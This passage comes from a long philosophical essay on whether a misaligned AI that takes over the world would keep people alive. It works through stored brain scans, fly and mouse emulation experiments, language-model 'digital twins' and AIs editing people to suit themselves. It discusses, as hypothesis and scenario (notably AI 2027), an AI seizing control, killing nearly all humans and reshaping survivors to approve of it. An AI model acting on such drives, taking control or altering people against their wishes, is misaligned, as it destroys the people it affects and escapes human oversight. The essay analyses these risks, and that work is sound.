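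Long reflection has led some philosophers to Cohen's view and others to utilitarianism. They are the nearest thing we have to a test of what such reflection does to this concern, so their disagreement is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that reflection would remove an AI's concern for Ana. It also supports Habryka's claim that the result depends a great deal on where a mind starts.

### Leaving alone those who are already there

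Vladimir Nesov proposes that an AI might spare people without caring much about them. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he suggests that AIs trained on human culture are likely to end up respecting other beings' boundaries. This respect would give them no reason to create humans if there were none, but they would avoid violating the boundaries of existing humans "specifically because they are already present", and they would treat a planet of octopus people the same way.

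Respect for boundaries constrains what the AI does. It doesn't give the AI a quantity to increase, so the AI can't do better by replacing Ana with two happier people. The AI also doesn't need to know whether a replica would be Ana, because cutting up her brain while she sleeps crosses a boundary either way, just as operating on someone without asking is wrong even if the operation goes well.

Nesov took the idea of boundaries from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Some readers complained that Critch had offered a perspective with little argument for it. Others thought the everyday idea of respecting people's autonomy was clear enough for this purpose. Nesov also responded to the worry about reflection. He expects that if an AI with messy, humanlike principles builds a more single-minded successor, it will design the successor's goals not to conflict with those principles.

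The proposal protects Ana's body only if the AI draws the boundary around her body. Nesov concedes that humanity might get only "some virtual world in a tiny corner of existence". Elsewhere he says that, as a first approximation, respecting someone means treating them and their surroundings as a closed computation and letting it run undisturbed. An AI that thought of Ana as a computation might believe it could move that computation out of her flat without crossing any boundary.

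## Stored scans and incomplete copies

An AI that has scanned Ana's brain could store the scan for a million years before running it, or never run it. It could also make a rougher scan that leaves out detail it thinks she can do without, or skip the scan and build an imitation of her from her messages and photographs.

An AI that saves people gives up mostly time, and it saves little of that time by leaving scans unrun, because scanning a person takes just as long whether or not anyone runs the scan afterwards. A rougher scan could be quicker, and an imitation made from existing records might not delay the AI at all. An AI in a hurry therefore has more reason to make poor copies than to make good ones and leave them in storage.

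### Saved for a buyer

Soares thinks an AI might well save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but he still says that the AI would kill everyone. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he explains that every plausible future he sees for humanity passes through something he would call death, such as a fire that consumes everyone's bodies. He points out that people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding that the friends may live on somewhere else.

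A commenter objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with the distant galaxies. The commenter argued that if an AI would probably keep people in some form, telling them they will almost certainly be killed frightens them with a falsehood, and compared this to climate activists claiming that missing one emissions target will soon kill everyone.

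In a later exchange with Christiano, Soares said that most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them. He thinks most would call it death if industry destroyed their bodies while the AI kept a backup of them to run later. He thinks this holds whether the AI then altered the backup beyond recognition, put it in an alien zoo or gave it a lovely future at some distant benefactor's expense. But he was somewhat persuaded that never mentioning that an AI might run such backups could mislead people. He considered adding a footnote explaining that when he says he expects everyone to die, he doesn't necessarily mean that nobody will ever simulate them, though he didn't expect it to comfort many people.

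His guess about most people fits philosophers' views on uploading, since twice as many call it death as call it survival. The footnote would still be worth having for the minority who disagree, because they believe a person can survive if somebody later runs their backup.

### The memory bank in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes stored brain scans in one of its two endings. In mid-2030 an AI that controls most of the world's industry decides people are too much in its way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Robots then scan the victims' brains and put the copies in memory "for future study or revival". By 2035 all that survives from the human era is a memory bank holding these scans and the genomes of the Earth's animals and plants.

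A footnote to the sentence about the scans reads, "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." The main text takes the opposite view and ends by saying that civilisation has a glorious future "but not with us".

The AI in this story has little concern for people. It is driven mostly to do research and to gain knowledge and resources, so it has a reason to keep the scans but no obvious reason to run them as people who could enjoy their lives. The scenario also mentions theoretical reasons to expect no aliens within about fifty million light years. If that is right, the AI could not sell the scans to aliens for tens of millions of years.

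### A scan that nobody runs

On the biological view, storage changes nothing. Ana died in the scanner, and the AI has kept a very good picture of her.

The psychological-continuity view requires a later person with the right links to Ana. A file isn't a person, and it no more remembers driving a bus than a diary does. If nobody ever runs the scan, she is dead. If somebody does, the Wide version of the view, which allows the links to have any reliable cause, seems to imply that she comes back. Parfit's traveller also has neither a body nor a mind during the minutes his signal takes to reach Mars. If he survives that gap, it is hard to see why Ana couldn't survive one of fifty million years.

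So whether the scan ended Ana's life for good depends on what somebody does with a file in the distant future. This is less strange than it sounds, because whether a clock has stopped for good also depends on whether anyone repairs it, although the clock still exists in the meantime.

The pattern view doesn't settle whether a stored scan preserves Ana. If a person is like a message, as Moravec thought, she isn't lost while the AI keeps her scan. But in Gäb's version of the argument, a mind is a pattern of information processing, and a file in storage doesn't process anything. On the further-fact view, nobody could say whether running the scan would bring her back.

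Moravec's version is the dangerous one for an AI to hold. Even if Ana survives in storage, she has no more experiences there than someone who never wakes from a coma. But an AI that took her to be a message could scan eight billion people, store the scans and believe it had saved everybody. If it cared only about keeping people in existence, it would have no reason to run the scans.

An AI that cared about what people want would not be content with only storing their scans, since almost nobody wants to exist only as a file. It might still store them for a while if it was short of power early on and meant to run everyone later. Ana would then be relying on it to keep the same values until it ran her scan.

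### What neuroscientists think a preserved brain contains

Some people already pay to have their brains preserved after death, hoping that someone will one day revive or upload them. In one method, aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, technicians fix the brain with chemicals and then cool it until nothing in it changes. This stops all activity and loses the electrical and chemical gradients, but it keeps the wiring and probably leaves most of the molecules in place. Unlike a scan, it also keeps the brain itself, which matters to anyone who thinks survival requires the same brain.

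Whether a brain in that condition still holds the person's memories is partly a scientific question. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about it between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 were invited because they had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 because they were listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference.

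Survey respondents considered a laboratory animal whose preservation had gone perfectly. Their median estimate was a 41% chance that its brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. For a complete emulation that reproduced the animal's memory-based behaviour, the median was 40% if scientists had activity recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they had also recorded from this animal's own brain cells.

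In *AI 2027*, the robots scan people who are already dead, so nobody makes that second kind of recording. To get the better odds, an AI would have to study Ana's brain while she was alive, which takes time.

*According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying*, a later survey of doctors, says the typical neuroscientist gave a 40% probability. That is a little misleading, because the neuroscientists' answers about decoding memories had peaks near 10% and 75%, so many thought it unlikely to work and many thought it probably would. Knowledge of memory had no clear effect on the answers. The memory researchers gave a lower median than the conference group, 30% against 50%, but the difference could be due to chance.

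The response rates were only 12% and 7%, and people who find brain preservation interesting were probably more likely to reply. Kendziorra also works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has a stake in the answer. None of this explains why those who did reply disagreed with each other.

They also disagreed about how much detail matters. Of them, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly, not of molecular detail. But a majority also thought that reading a memory from a static brain would require knowing the types and locations of individual molecules in at least some cases.

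An AI deciding whether to keep the images of a whole brain or only a list of its connections would find the images more than a million times larger. A team from Harvard and Google imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex with an electron microscope and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.7 × 10²¹ bytes, while a list of its roughly hundred trillion connections, at ten bytes each, would need about 10¹⁵ bytes. If the 70.5% are right, the list might contain nearly everything that makes Ana's memories hers, but if they are wrong, an AI that kept only the list would delete Ana along with the images.

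### What the simulated flies can do

The median neuroscientist in the survey expected the first emulation of a worm around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125. An AI that had taken over would presumably work faster than the neuroscientists assumed. But experiments, mostly on fruit flies, already give some evidence of how much a copy can leave out and still work.

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the wiring diagram of a fly's brain into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. They adjusted only the overall strength of the connections, until sugar on the fly's taste neurons made the neuron that extends its feeding tube fire at about 80% of its maximum. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the tuned model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right.

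In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. It released a video in which the fly walks to some food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), claims much less. The engineers chose by hand how strongly a few of the brain's output neurons would affect the body, and software trained to imitate real flies moved the legs. Simulated vision fed into the brain but affected behaviour so little that the engineers call it "decorative". Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely missing.

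Two weeks later, a University of Washington group attached a network based on a nematode worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body, as reported in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. The network could control the body, even though worms have no legs. If trained software can produce a fly-like walk from a worm's wiring, then a fly-like walk is poor evidence that the wiring behind it is a fly's.

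The videos multiplied in September, when Google and the Janelia research campus released a map of a male fly's whole nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons according to TechSpot. People online soon had virtual flies playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations had no full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly had trained it heavily on a single song, and the fly made little use of what it saw.

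A more careful test followed in October. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) built a network of 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, without training any of it. They took the connections, and the number of synapses in each, from microscope images. The images also gave evidence of which chemical each neuron releases, which the researchers used to decide whether it excites or inhibits its targets. They assumed that all neurons follow the same simple equations, and left out electrical synapses, spontaneous activity and the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave.

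The researchers first stimulated 15 pathways whose roles in real flies are known. Seven behaved as they should. Some of the others failed for reasons they could trace. For example, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump didn't drive its muscle, because in a real fly the link is partly electrical and the wiring diagram records only the chemical part. When the researchers added the electrical part by hand, the pathway worked.

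Then they put the network in a simulated body and let it look for sources of odour behind walls, along with several controls.

| What controlled the simulated fly | Odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| The measured wiring | 95% |
| Shuffled wiring, with each neuron keeping its number of connections | 18% |
| The measured wiring without the mushroom body, where flies learn about odours | 11% |
| A random walk | 7% |

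So the real wiring did something that a random network of the same size could not. But the simulated fly found its way even though the activity in its mushroom body was badly wrong. In a real fly, 5 to 10% of the mushroom body cells that encode odours respond to any given smell. In the model, about two thirds of them fired whatever the smell, and once started they kept firing with no smell present.

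The fault showed up when Minnick and colleagues taught the fly to avoid an odour by weakening certain synapses whenever a simulated punishment signal arrived. All 20 flies reached the source of the odour before training, and none did afterwards. But flies that received the punishment without the odour learned to avoid the odour just as well. The flies learned from the pairing of odour and punishment, as real flies do, only after the researchers reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its strength.

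Another of their experiments is even more relevant to Ana. The researchers had written a rule that turned the body towards or away from an odour according to a single number from the mushroom body. When they removed the mushroom body, none of the 20 flies found any of the three odour sources. When they then fixed the number at about its usual value, all 20 found all three. One constant had replaced 4,608 neurons in the part of the brain where the fly would have kept any memory of smells, and anyone judging the fly by whether it found the odour would have noticed no loss.

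In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) reported a similarly mixed result in November. Reflexes survived when engineered actuators moved the body, but coordination needed stand-ins. A researcher at MIT's McGovern Institute has concluded that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and imaging of the whole animal as it behaves.

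Work on mice has not got as far. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex, with some half a billion synapses, together with recordings of about 75,000 neurons made while that mouse watched films. This is the combination of structure and activity that raised the neuroscientists' median to 62%, but it covers only about a five-hundredth of the mouse's brain. Later that year the Allen Institute and Japanese partners ran a model of an entire mouse cortex on a supercomputer. They built it from data on many mice, so it doesn't copy any particular mouse, though it might satisfy an AI that cared for a kind rather than for individuals. According to Futurism, Eon next aims to emulate a mouse's brain, and eventually one on a human scale.

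Every behaviour in these fly experiments was either common to flies in general or taught to the simulation by the researchers. None of the experiments tested for anything a particular fly had learned before it died. As Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues say of the 2024 model, it reproduced instinct and not an individual's long-term memory. Individual memory is what matters for Ana, because an emulation that ate, walked and flinched like a human being but remembered nothing of her life would be somebody else.

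### People rebuilt from records

An AI could also try to copy Ana from what she has said and done, without looking at her brain. Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried this approach with language models in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours about their lives, then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would.

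The simulations matched 69% of people's answers to a standard social survey. When the same people took the survey again two weeks later, they matched 81% of their own earlier answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's headline result, that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Simulations given only a person's age, sex, race and political views scored about 71% on the same scale, so two hours of conversation added only about 14 percentage points.

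In 2025 Olivier Toubia and colleagues found much the same with "digital twins" of 2,058 people, made from their answers to more than 500 questions. The twins correctly predicted 72% of the people's new answers, while the people themselves repeated 82% of their own answers when asked again.

In another large test that year, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Tianyi Peng, Toubia and colleagues ran 19 new studies on people and their twins and compared their answers on 164 measures. The average correlation was only about 0.2, so the twins' answers accounted for roughly 4% of the differences between people. The twins also differed less from one another than the people did. Detailed personal information helped predict who would score higher than whom, but it barely improved predictions of a person's exact answer.

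These results are compatible, because a model can be highly accurate with little information about the individual. If 80% of people say they would return a lost wallet, a model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time without any information about Ana. The correlation is a better test of whether the twin has captured what sets her apart.

A superintelligent AI with Ana's phone, her letters and her sister's recollections would imitate Ana far better than a language model from 2025. It might predict nearly everything she would say in company. But it couldn't recover what left no trace in any record, such as what she thought about on the last bus one night in 1994, and could only invent something that sounded like her.

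### How much has to match

No copy will be perfect, but it doesn't have to be. Ana herself loses memories every day. Parfit's test for strong connectedness requires only half the usual number of connections, so a scan that kept two thirds of Ana's memories and habits could pass.

Counting connections is a crude test, though. An emulation that forgot every bus timetable might lose as many connections as one that forgot Ana's sister, but almost anyone would mind forgetting the sister more. Parfit can accept this, since he thinks connectedness matters in itself and comes in degrees, so an emulation that passes his test can still have lost a good deal.

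The copy also wouldn't know what was missing. Suppose the AI saves time with a rough scan, and Ana's emulation has no memory of the twelve years she shared a bedroom with her sister. Her sister would notice at once. But the sister's emulation wouldn't notice if it had the same gap, or if the AI had filled both gaps with the same invented childhood. With the invented childhood, the two could reminisce happily about things that never happened.

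Invented memories don't help Ana survive, even if they happen to be true. On any version of the view that requires a reliable cause, the emulation must remember the last bus of the night because Ana was on it, not because an AI guessed that a woman like her would have been.

Memories taken from records are harder to judge. If Ana described her first day on the buses in a letter, and the AI uses the letter to give the copy an apparent memory of that day, then her experience caused the memory through the letter. Parfit's Widest version would count this, and the Wide version might if the process were reliable enough. But a letter may record only that it rained and that a passenger was rude, and the AI would have to supply everything else the copy seems to remember about that day. A biographer who knew all Ana's letters by heart would know more about her past than most people do, but nobody would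 think the biographer was Ana.

So that an emulation's memories can be tested, Ana could write down a hundred things she has never told anyone and seal the list in an envelope that the AI can't read. An emulation that got them right would almost certainly have her memories, whereas an imitation built from records would fail. She would have to write the list before the scan, because after a destructive scan nobody is left who knows the answers.

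Passing it wouldn't show that the emulation had experiences. Chalmers's argument that consciousness would survive replacement applies to a system that keeps the brain's organisation down to a fine grain. The more of that detail an AI leaves out, the less the argument applies, and it doesn't apply at all to a language model that talks like Ana.

An AI that cared for Ana herself would have good reason to record detail it wasn't sure she needed. Suppose a finer scan of everyone takes an extra week, and each year of delay means giving up a billionth of the AI's resources. The extra week would then mean giving up about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of its resources. An AI that would give up a millionth of its resources to keep people alive should accept the delay if the finer scan raised their chance of surviving by more than 0.002 percentage points. Neuroscientists are divided about where memories are stored, so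 a finer scan could easily raise the chance by that much.

This reasoning fails for an AI whose care responds to behaviour. Training could naturally produce such an AI. If developers reward an AI when the people it talks to seem pleased, and it knows those people only through their words, it may come to want there to be someone who talks like Ana and seems content. It could know that an imitation had none of her memories and felt nothing, and still be satisfied with it. Similarly, the rule that steered the simulated fly worked equally well with a constant in place of a mushroom body.

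Scanning people would waste this AI's time, because it would have to gather them up and keep them waiting. It can use her messages to build an imitation that will thank it every morning for the flat, and it can do this while its factories are already spreading over her street.

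## People altered to suit the AI

An AI that wants Ana to thank it for the flat every morning could keep her alive in her own body and adjust her brain until she was grateful, rather than replace her with an imitation. It could do the same to her emulation, probably more easily. Somebody who began as Ana would go on living, and her neighbours might just think she had cheered up. It is unclear how much the AI could change Ana before she had died, or whether surviving the changes would do her much good.

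### Why an AI that wanted people might edit them

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's preferences would distort one another, as human preferences do. Many people want to preserve nature, but nature includes larvae that chew tunnels through living flesh. People with good enough technology would probably make the larvae anaesthetise their victims, if they let the larvae exist at all. They would still preserve nature, but without the parts they couldn't tolerate.

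An AI that wanted to preserve humans would have other preferences too, and humans would offend some of them. If it disliked waste, it might feel roughly the way people feel about parasites when Ana forgets the milk and has to walk back to the shop. It could act on such preferences without surgery. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an AI lets humanity grow and change but keeps steering it towards the AI's own odd tastes.

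A missing preference could do as much damage as an extra one. They imagine an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty. It would find the best possible day and repeat it for ever, though they don't think anyone is likely to build such an AI. If Ana had to relive the same perfect Tuesday a million times, the AI would probably have to edit her memory or her capacity for boredom to keep it perfect.

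One weakness of the comparison with parasites is that people, unlike larvae, can object. In his 2023 exchange with Soares, Christiano said that if ordinary people try to help some creatures and find that the creatures hate it, they will try to help in a different way. He thought some utilitarians might continue anyway, but that this was unusual.

But people who care about others and have strong opinions about how they should live do sometimes alter them over their objections. Richard Henry Pratt founded a boarding school in Pennsylvania in 1879 where Native American children had to give up their languages, clothes and names. In 1892 he said the aim should be to "kill the Indian in him, and save the man". Pratt thought he was helping, even though the children and their families were able to tell him otherwise.

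Still, the editing argument doesn't establish how large the edits would be. They could be small, as when someone removes malaria from a forest and leaves nearly all of the forest as it was.

### When the AI likes something else slightly better

Soares also argues that slight care might do nothing for people as they are. Even if an AI would give up a millionth of its resources for them, it won't do so if it could spend those resources on something similar that it likes more. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but he would rather spend the $5 satisfying them in a way that led the fish to become wiser and learn the meaning of friendship. He also guesses that humans who met a young alien civilisation would teach it about friendship instead of just granting its wishes.

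The choice condition used earlier for uploads shows how this works. With v again for what the AI would give up and c for the cost, an AI choosing between people as they are (O) and altered people (A) leaves them as they are only when

v_O − v_A > c_O − c_A.

If the AI likes altered people better, the left side is negative, so it would leave people unaltered only if altering them took more resources than the change was worth to it. Suppose the AI would give up a millionth of its resources for people as they are, and 1% more than that for people with a few edits. Editing them is then worth 10⁻⁸ of its resources. If each year of delay loses the AI a billionth of its resources, editing would justify a ten-year delay. But the AI may not need to delay, because it can put people in shelters, keep building, and edit them when it has time.

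More care doesn't help here, because an AI that cared a hundred times as much but had the same tastes would go to a hundred times as much trouble to edit people.

Whether an altered person would satisfy the AI depends on what it cares about. If it cares that Ana gets what she wants, and she wants to stay as she is, an edited Ana is a poor substitute, however appealing. Soares replied to Christiano that creatures don't have very consistent preferences, and might agree to every step in a series of changes that leads somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Another participant asked why anyone who worried about this couldn't just leave the creatures alone. That would work for an AI that is afraid of changing people by accident, but an AI that likes the results of the changes has no reason to leave people alone.

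Soares began the exchange expecting that AIs would mostly kill people without altering them. He thought an AI could care about "weak agents" in so many ways that few of them would involve keeping existing humans around, even in a warped form. By the end he had moved somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep people alive and warp them in a direction it preferred, though he didn't present this as good news. He thought Christiano's arguments might support a chance of at least one in a thousand, but he wasn't sure where his view would settle.

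Habryka doubted that an AI's concern for existing people would survive reflection. He expected any remaining concern to attach to an idealised version of a human, which he called a superstimulus, a term from the study of animal behaviour. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill for food, and the biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands. An AI might similarly find some invented creature more worth caring about than any real person. Habryka speculated that for a language model, the creature might be a mind extremely well suited to producing internet text. He doubted that many such creatures would count as human by his own standards.

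### Creatures that approve of everything

The *AI 2027* ending in which robots store scans of dead people also includes living creatures a little like Habryka's. These creatures, which are "to humans what corgis are to wolves", sit in something like offices all day, look at readouts of what is going on and excitedly approve of all of it. Their approval satisfies some of the drives of Agent-4, the AI whose version of utopia now covers the Earth.

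Agent-4 got its drives from training, which kept whatever made it score best. The scenario doesn't explain where its drive for approval came from, but it probably came from people and other AIs repeatedly reviewing its results and marking them as good. Once Agent-4's successors could rearrange the planet, they preserved the human capacity to approve of results.

The AI kills nearly everyone and then bioengineers these creatures, none of which is an altered person. Similarly, breeders produced corgis from wolves over many generations, but no individual wolf became a corgi. So on every view that makes survival depend on the past, none of the dead survives as one of these creatures.

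Suppose Agent-4 had started with living people instead, and had altered Ana, a retired bus driver, until she sat in an office approving of everything. The creature at the next desk, grown in a tank, might have the same tastes and the same smile. Both would satisfy Agent-4's drives equally, and growing a new creature might well be easier than altering Ana.

This makes the most extreme alterations less likely than they first seem. The more an AI wants to change people, the less reason it has to start with people at all. An AI is more likely to alter Ana if it cares about her in particular, at least a little, and would like her to be somewhat different.

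### Aliens who offer to remove pain

In *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a novella Yudkowsky wrote partly to illustrate points about ethics, the Super Happy People want to alter humans and care about them a great deal. These aliens have eliminated their own suffering and feel other minds' feelings as their own. A human starship meets both them and the Babyeaters, a species that eats most of its own children and considers this the height of goodness. The children are conscious and suffer terribly, and when the Super Happy People learn about them, most of the Super Happy crew are too upset to work.

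The Super Happy officer who takes command tells the humans that they are a problem too. Humans still have bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles, and her species shares all of it. She could perhaps accept adults who choose to suffer, but human children haven't made that choice.

Her people propose a bargain that would change everyone. They would rid humans of pain and alter the Babyeaters so that the children they eat are never conscious. In return, they would adopt some human values, such as an interest in art and jokes. Both they and the humans would also adopt the Babyeaters' desire to eat infants, but only infants that have never been conscious.

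The conservationists in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument want to preserve nature, but this wish competes with their other wishes. The Super Happy People want to change humans because they care about them. An AI that cared about how people feel, but not very much about what they want, could also want to change them.

Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In *Normal Ending*, humanity accepts the bargain. In the other, the crew blow up a human colony's star to cut the aliens off from Earth. The colony's fifteen billion people have less than four hours to get out, too little time to evacuate even a tenth of the children.

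Some readers thought the second ending was plainly worse. One asked whether a life without suffering, plus an odd new taste in food, was bad enough to justify killing billions of people. But the same reader doubted that anyone could take pain out of a human brain and leave the rest alone, and suspected that the result wouldn't be human at all. Another suggested switching pain off by default and letting people switch it back on. Someone discussing *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter in which the captain agrees to terms, thought the captain should first have asked for the aliens' ability to share feelings, so that humans could understand the offer. But humans with the new ability would already be altered when they judged the rest of the bargain.

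There is a little real evidence about life without pain. Many people born unable to feel it injure themselves badly, because nothing warns them. But in 2019 doctors described Jo Cameron, a retired teacher in Scotland who had felt almost no pain or anxiety in her life, apparently because of two genetic variations. She was forgetful, and she sometimes noticed she was burning herself only when she smelled it. Yet she had worked, married and raised children, and nobody would say she wasn't human. If the Super Happy People could make Ana like Cameron, it is hard to believe Ana would have died.

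### How far the change can go

Parfit adapts a series of cases from Williams and calls it the Psychological Spectrum. A surgeon has a row of switches connected to a patient's brain, and each switch replaces a few of the patient's memories and traits with a few of Napoleon's. If the surgeon uses one switch, the patient wakes up slightly changed, but if he uses all of them, whoever wakes up has Napoleon's character and apparent memories and none of the patient's.

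Williams thought that a patient who expected pain after the operation should fear it however many switches the surgeon meant to use. No single switch seems enough to make the pain somebody else's. If Williams is right, the patient survives even if the surgeon uses every switch, and the psychological-continuity view is false.

Parfit answers that the patient doesn't necessarily survive just because each step is small. He describes another series in which the surgeon also replaces the patient's cells, a few at a time, until the person on the table is exactly like Greta Garbo at thirty. Each step is as small as before, yet nobody thinks that she is the patient. Parfit thinks that in the middle of such a series, whether the patient is still alive is an empty question, like the one about the revived club.

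If an AI edited Ana, each switch would make her more like its favourite creature instead of more like Napoleon. After the first few switches, she would stop resenting the AI for taking over the world. After more, she would no longer care about her sister, and after the last, she would sit in an office and love the readouts.

On the psychological view, her survival could depend on how quickly the AI does this. Parfit's test, which asks for half the usual connections, only compares one day with the next. Suppose the AI replaces 1% of what is left of Ana's original memories and traits each day. Every day passes the test easily, so the chain never breaks. But after n days the share of the original Ana that remains is

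0.99ⁿ,

which falls to about a half after 69 days and 2.6% after a year. If the AI had made the same changes overnight, she would have failed the test by a wide margin.

So a patient AI could turn Ana into almost anything without ending her life, judged by continuity alone. But Parfit also thinks connectedness matters, and only 2.6% of the direct connections are left. By that measure, Ana has lost nearly as much as if she had died, whichever method the AI used.

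### What people notice when someone changes

Counting connections treats all of Ana's traits alike. *The Essential Moral Self* (Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, 2014) reports five experiments on whether people think some traits matter more. In the first, people read about a man who has a brain transplant after an accident. In one version he thinks and acts as he did before. In others he can't recognise objects, has forgotten his past or has lost his moral conscience. People were least inclined to say he was still the same man when he had lost his conscience.

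In later experiments, people imagined pills that would each permanently change one mental trait, or imagined meeting an old friend after forty years. They consistently judged that changes to moral traits altered a person most, more than changes to memory and much more than changes to perception.

Strohminger and Nichols then studied cases where such changes had happened. *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015) reports their survey of 248 relatives and others close to people with one of three diseases. Alzheimer's disease usually damages memory first. Frontotemporal dementia often damages a person's manners, empathy and honesty. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a form of motor neurone disease, mainly affects movement, so it served as a comparison. Among other questions, the researchers asked how much the patient seemed like a stranger and whether the patient was still the same person underneath.

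Frontotemporal dementia had the largest effect on whether the patient seemed to be the same person, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis the smallest. When Strohminger and Nichols analysed the symptoms together, moral change was the main reason patients seemed to have become someone else, and memory loss had no measurable effect. The sense that the patient was no longer the same person also accounted for how much the disease had damaged the relationship.

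If people are right about this, Ana would remain more herself if an AI made her forget decades of bus routes than if it made her callous. But the families may have meant only that the patient had changed terribly. Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that studies of this kind measure how similar someone seems, not whether they still exist. A man may say that his wife has become a stranger, but she is still his wife, and he usually keeps visiting her.

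Another reason not to rely on these judgments is that they depend partly on whether the person changes for the better or worse. In a 2015 study, Kevin Tobia gave people versions of the story of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman whose character reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his skull. People were more likely to think he was no longer the same person if he had gone from kind to cruel than from cruel to kind. An AI that edited Ana to suit itself might well make her sweeter and more patient. Her neighbours would then be less likely to think she was a different person, and some might think the change had brought out her true self.

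### Surviving as an animal

On the biological view, Ana survives any edit that leaves her body alive, because memory and character play no part in survival. If the surgeon used every switch, she would be a woman who wrongly believed that she was Napoleon. (An AI that edits her emulation is, on this view, editing somebody else.)

But Ana would meet this standard even in a vegetative state, and an AI that put her in one could hardly say that it had looked after her. Supporters of the view don't claim otherwise. They are describing what a person is, and they can agree that being alive is worth little to someone who has lost everything else she cared about.

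The biological view arguably makes extreme alteration sound worse. If an AI used all the switches on Ana at once, a psychological theorist can say that it killed her and made someone new, who may have a nice life. A biological theorist has to say that the woman who loves the readouts is still Ana, and that the AI took away her love for her sister.

### Size, speed and choice

People change a great deal even without an AI altering them. Mathew Harris and colleagues (2016) traced 174 people whose teachers had rated their characters at 14 in a survey of Scottish schoolchildren. At 77, the participants rated themselves on the same six traits, including self-confidence and perseverance, and someone who knew them well rated them too. In the simplest comparison, the ratings at 14 and at 77 weren't significantly related for any trait. Different people did the rating at each age, which would hide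 some of the stability, and a further analysis did find a little. Even so, most of these people had probably changed more than Ana would if the AI only made her more patient, and we don't think of their changing as death.

If altering Ana to suit the AI is wrong, the size of the change can't be the only reason, because a small change can be worse than a large one. Suppose Ana has been depressed since she was a girl and a new drug lifts the depression. Her moods, her plans and much of her character change within months, and she is delighted. Now suppose instead that the AI changes only one thing, so that she no longer minds having lost the world. She is otherwise almost the same, but she can no longer be angry with the one who wronged her.

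Slowing the change down doesn't excuse it either. Editing Ana over a year produces the same woman as editing her overnight. The slower edit gives her some extra months as something like herself, which are worth having, but it also gives her less chance to notice the change. If she had woken up one morning adoring the readouts, her sister would have known at once that something was wrong.

It seems more promising to say that people should choose how they change, but some of the deepest changes are not chosen. Nobody chooses their upbringing, and few people choose to be widowed or grow old. People can also choose badly. Soares worries that an AI might give people the power to remake themselves before they are wise enough to use it, and points out that many teenagers have silly philosophies and might commit to them permanently if they could.

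People can even try to bind their later selves. Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit a large estate and means to give it to the peasants. He knows he may lose his ideals as he ages, so he signs a document that gives the land away, which only his wife can cancel. He asks her to promise never to cancel it, even if he begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he does beg her, and she can reasonably feel that she owes the promise to the young man she loved. His change was gradual and no one imposed it on him, but he had regarded it as a kind of death.

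The reason for the change seems to matter more. If Ana became patient over thirty years of driving a bus, her experiences made her patient, and she could explain what the passengers had taught her. If the AI makes her patient because it likes patience, none of that is true, and she would be bad-tempered if it had liked bad temper. Parents and teachers fall in between, since they shape children partly to suit themselves, but good ones stop when they see that it is doing harm.

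The two fictional cases differ on this test. Agent-4's creatures approve of everything because Agent-4 likes approval, and it would make them the same way even if that made them miserable. The Super Happy People want to alter humans because humans suffer, so they would have a reason to stop if the alteration made people's lives worse. In that respect they are more like doctors, but they decide by their own standards what counts as an illness and keep treating people who disagree.

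Some people would welcome being altered a good deal. *Are we the Wolves now?*, a forum essay about an AI that controls human breeding, suggests that the humans it bred might suffer far less than we do. It points out that dogs are generally happier in captivity than wolves are, and finds the usual objection about lost autonomy intuitive but hard to defend. Habryka's idealised humans might also keep more of what matters than he expects. For example, a wiser, healthier Ana who never forgot the milk could still love her sister and tell the same bad jokes.

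This argument is more convincing for new creatures than for Ana. A corgi hasn't lost anything by not being a wolf, but Ana already has a life, and how much of it she keeps depends on which parts the AI happens to like. The essay raises the possibility that the AI would breed such humans to accept their situation rather than question it. If the AI altered Ana to approve of everything, she would approve of the alteration too, so asking her afterwards wouldn't show whether it had gone too far. If it wants her opinion, it has to ask before it changes her.

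## Whether people would consent

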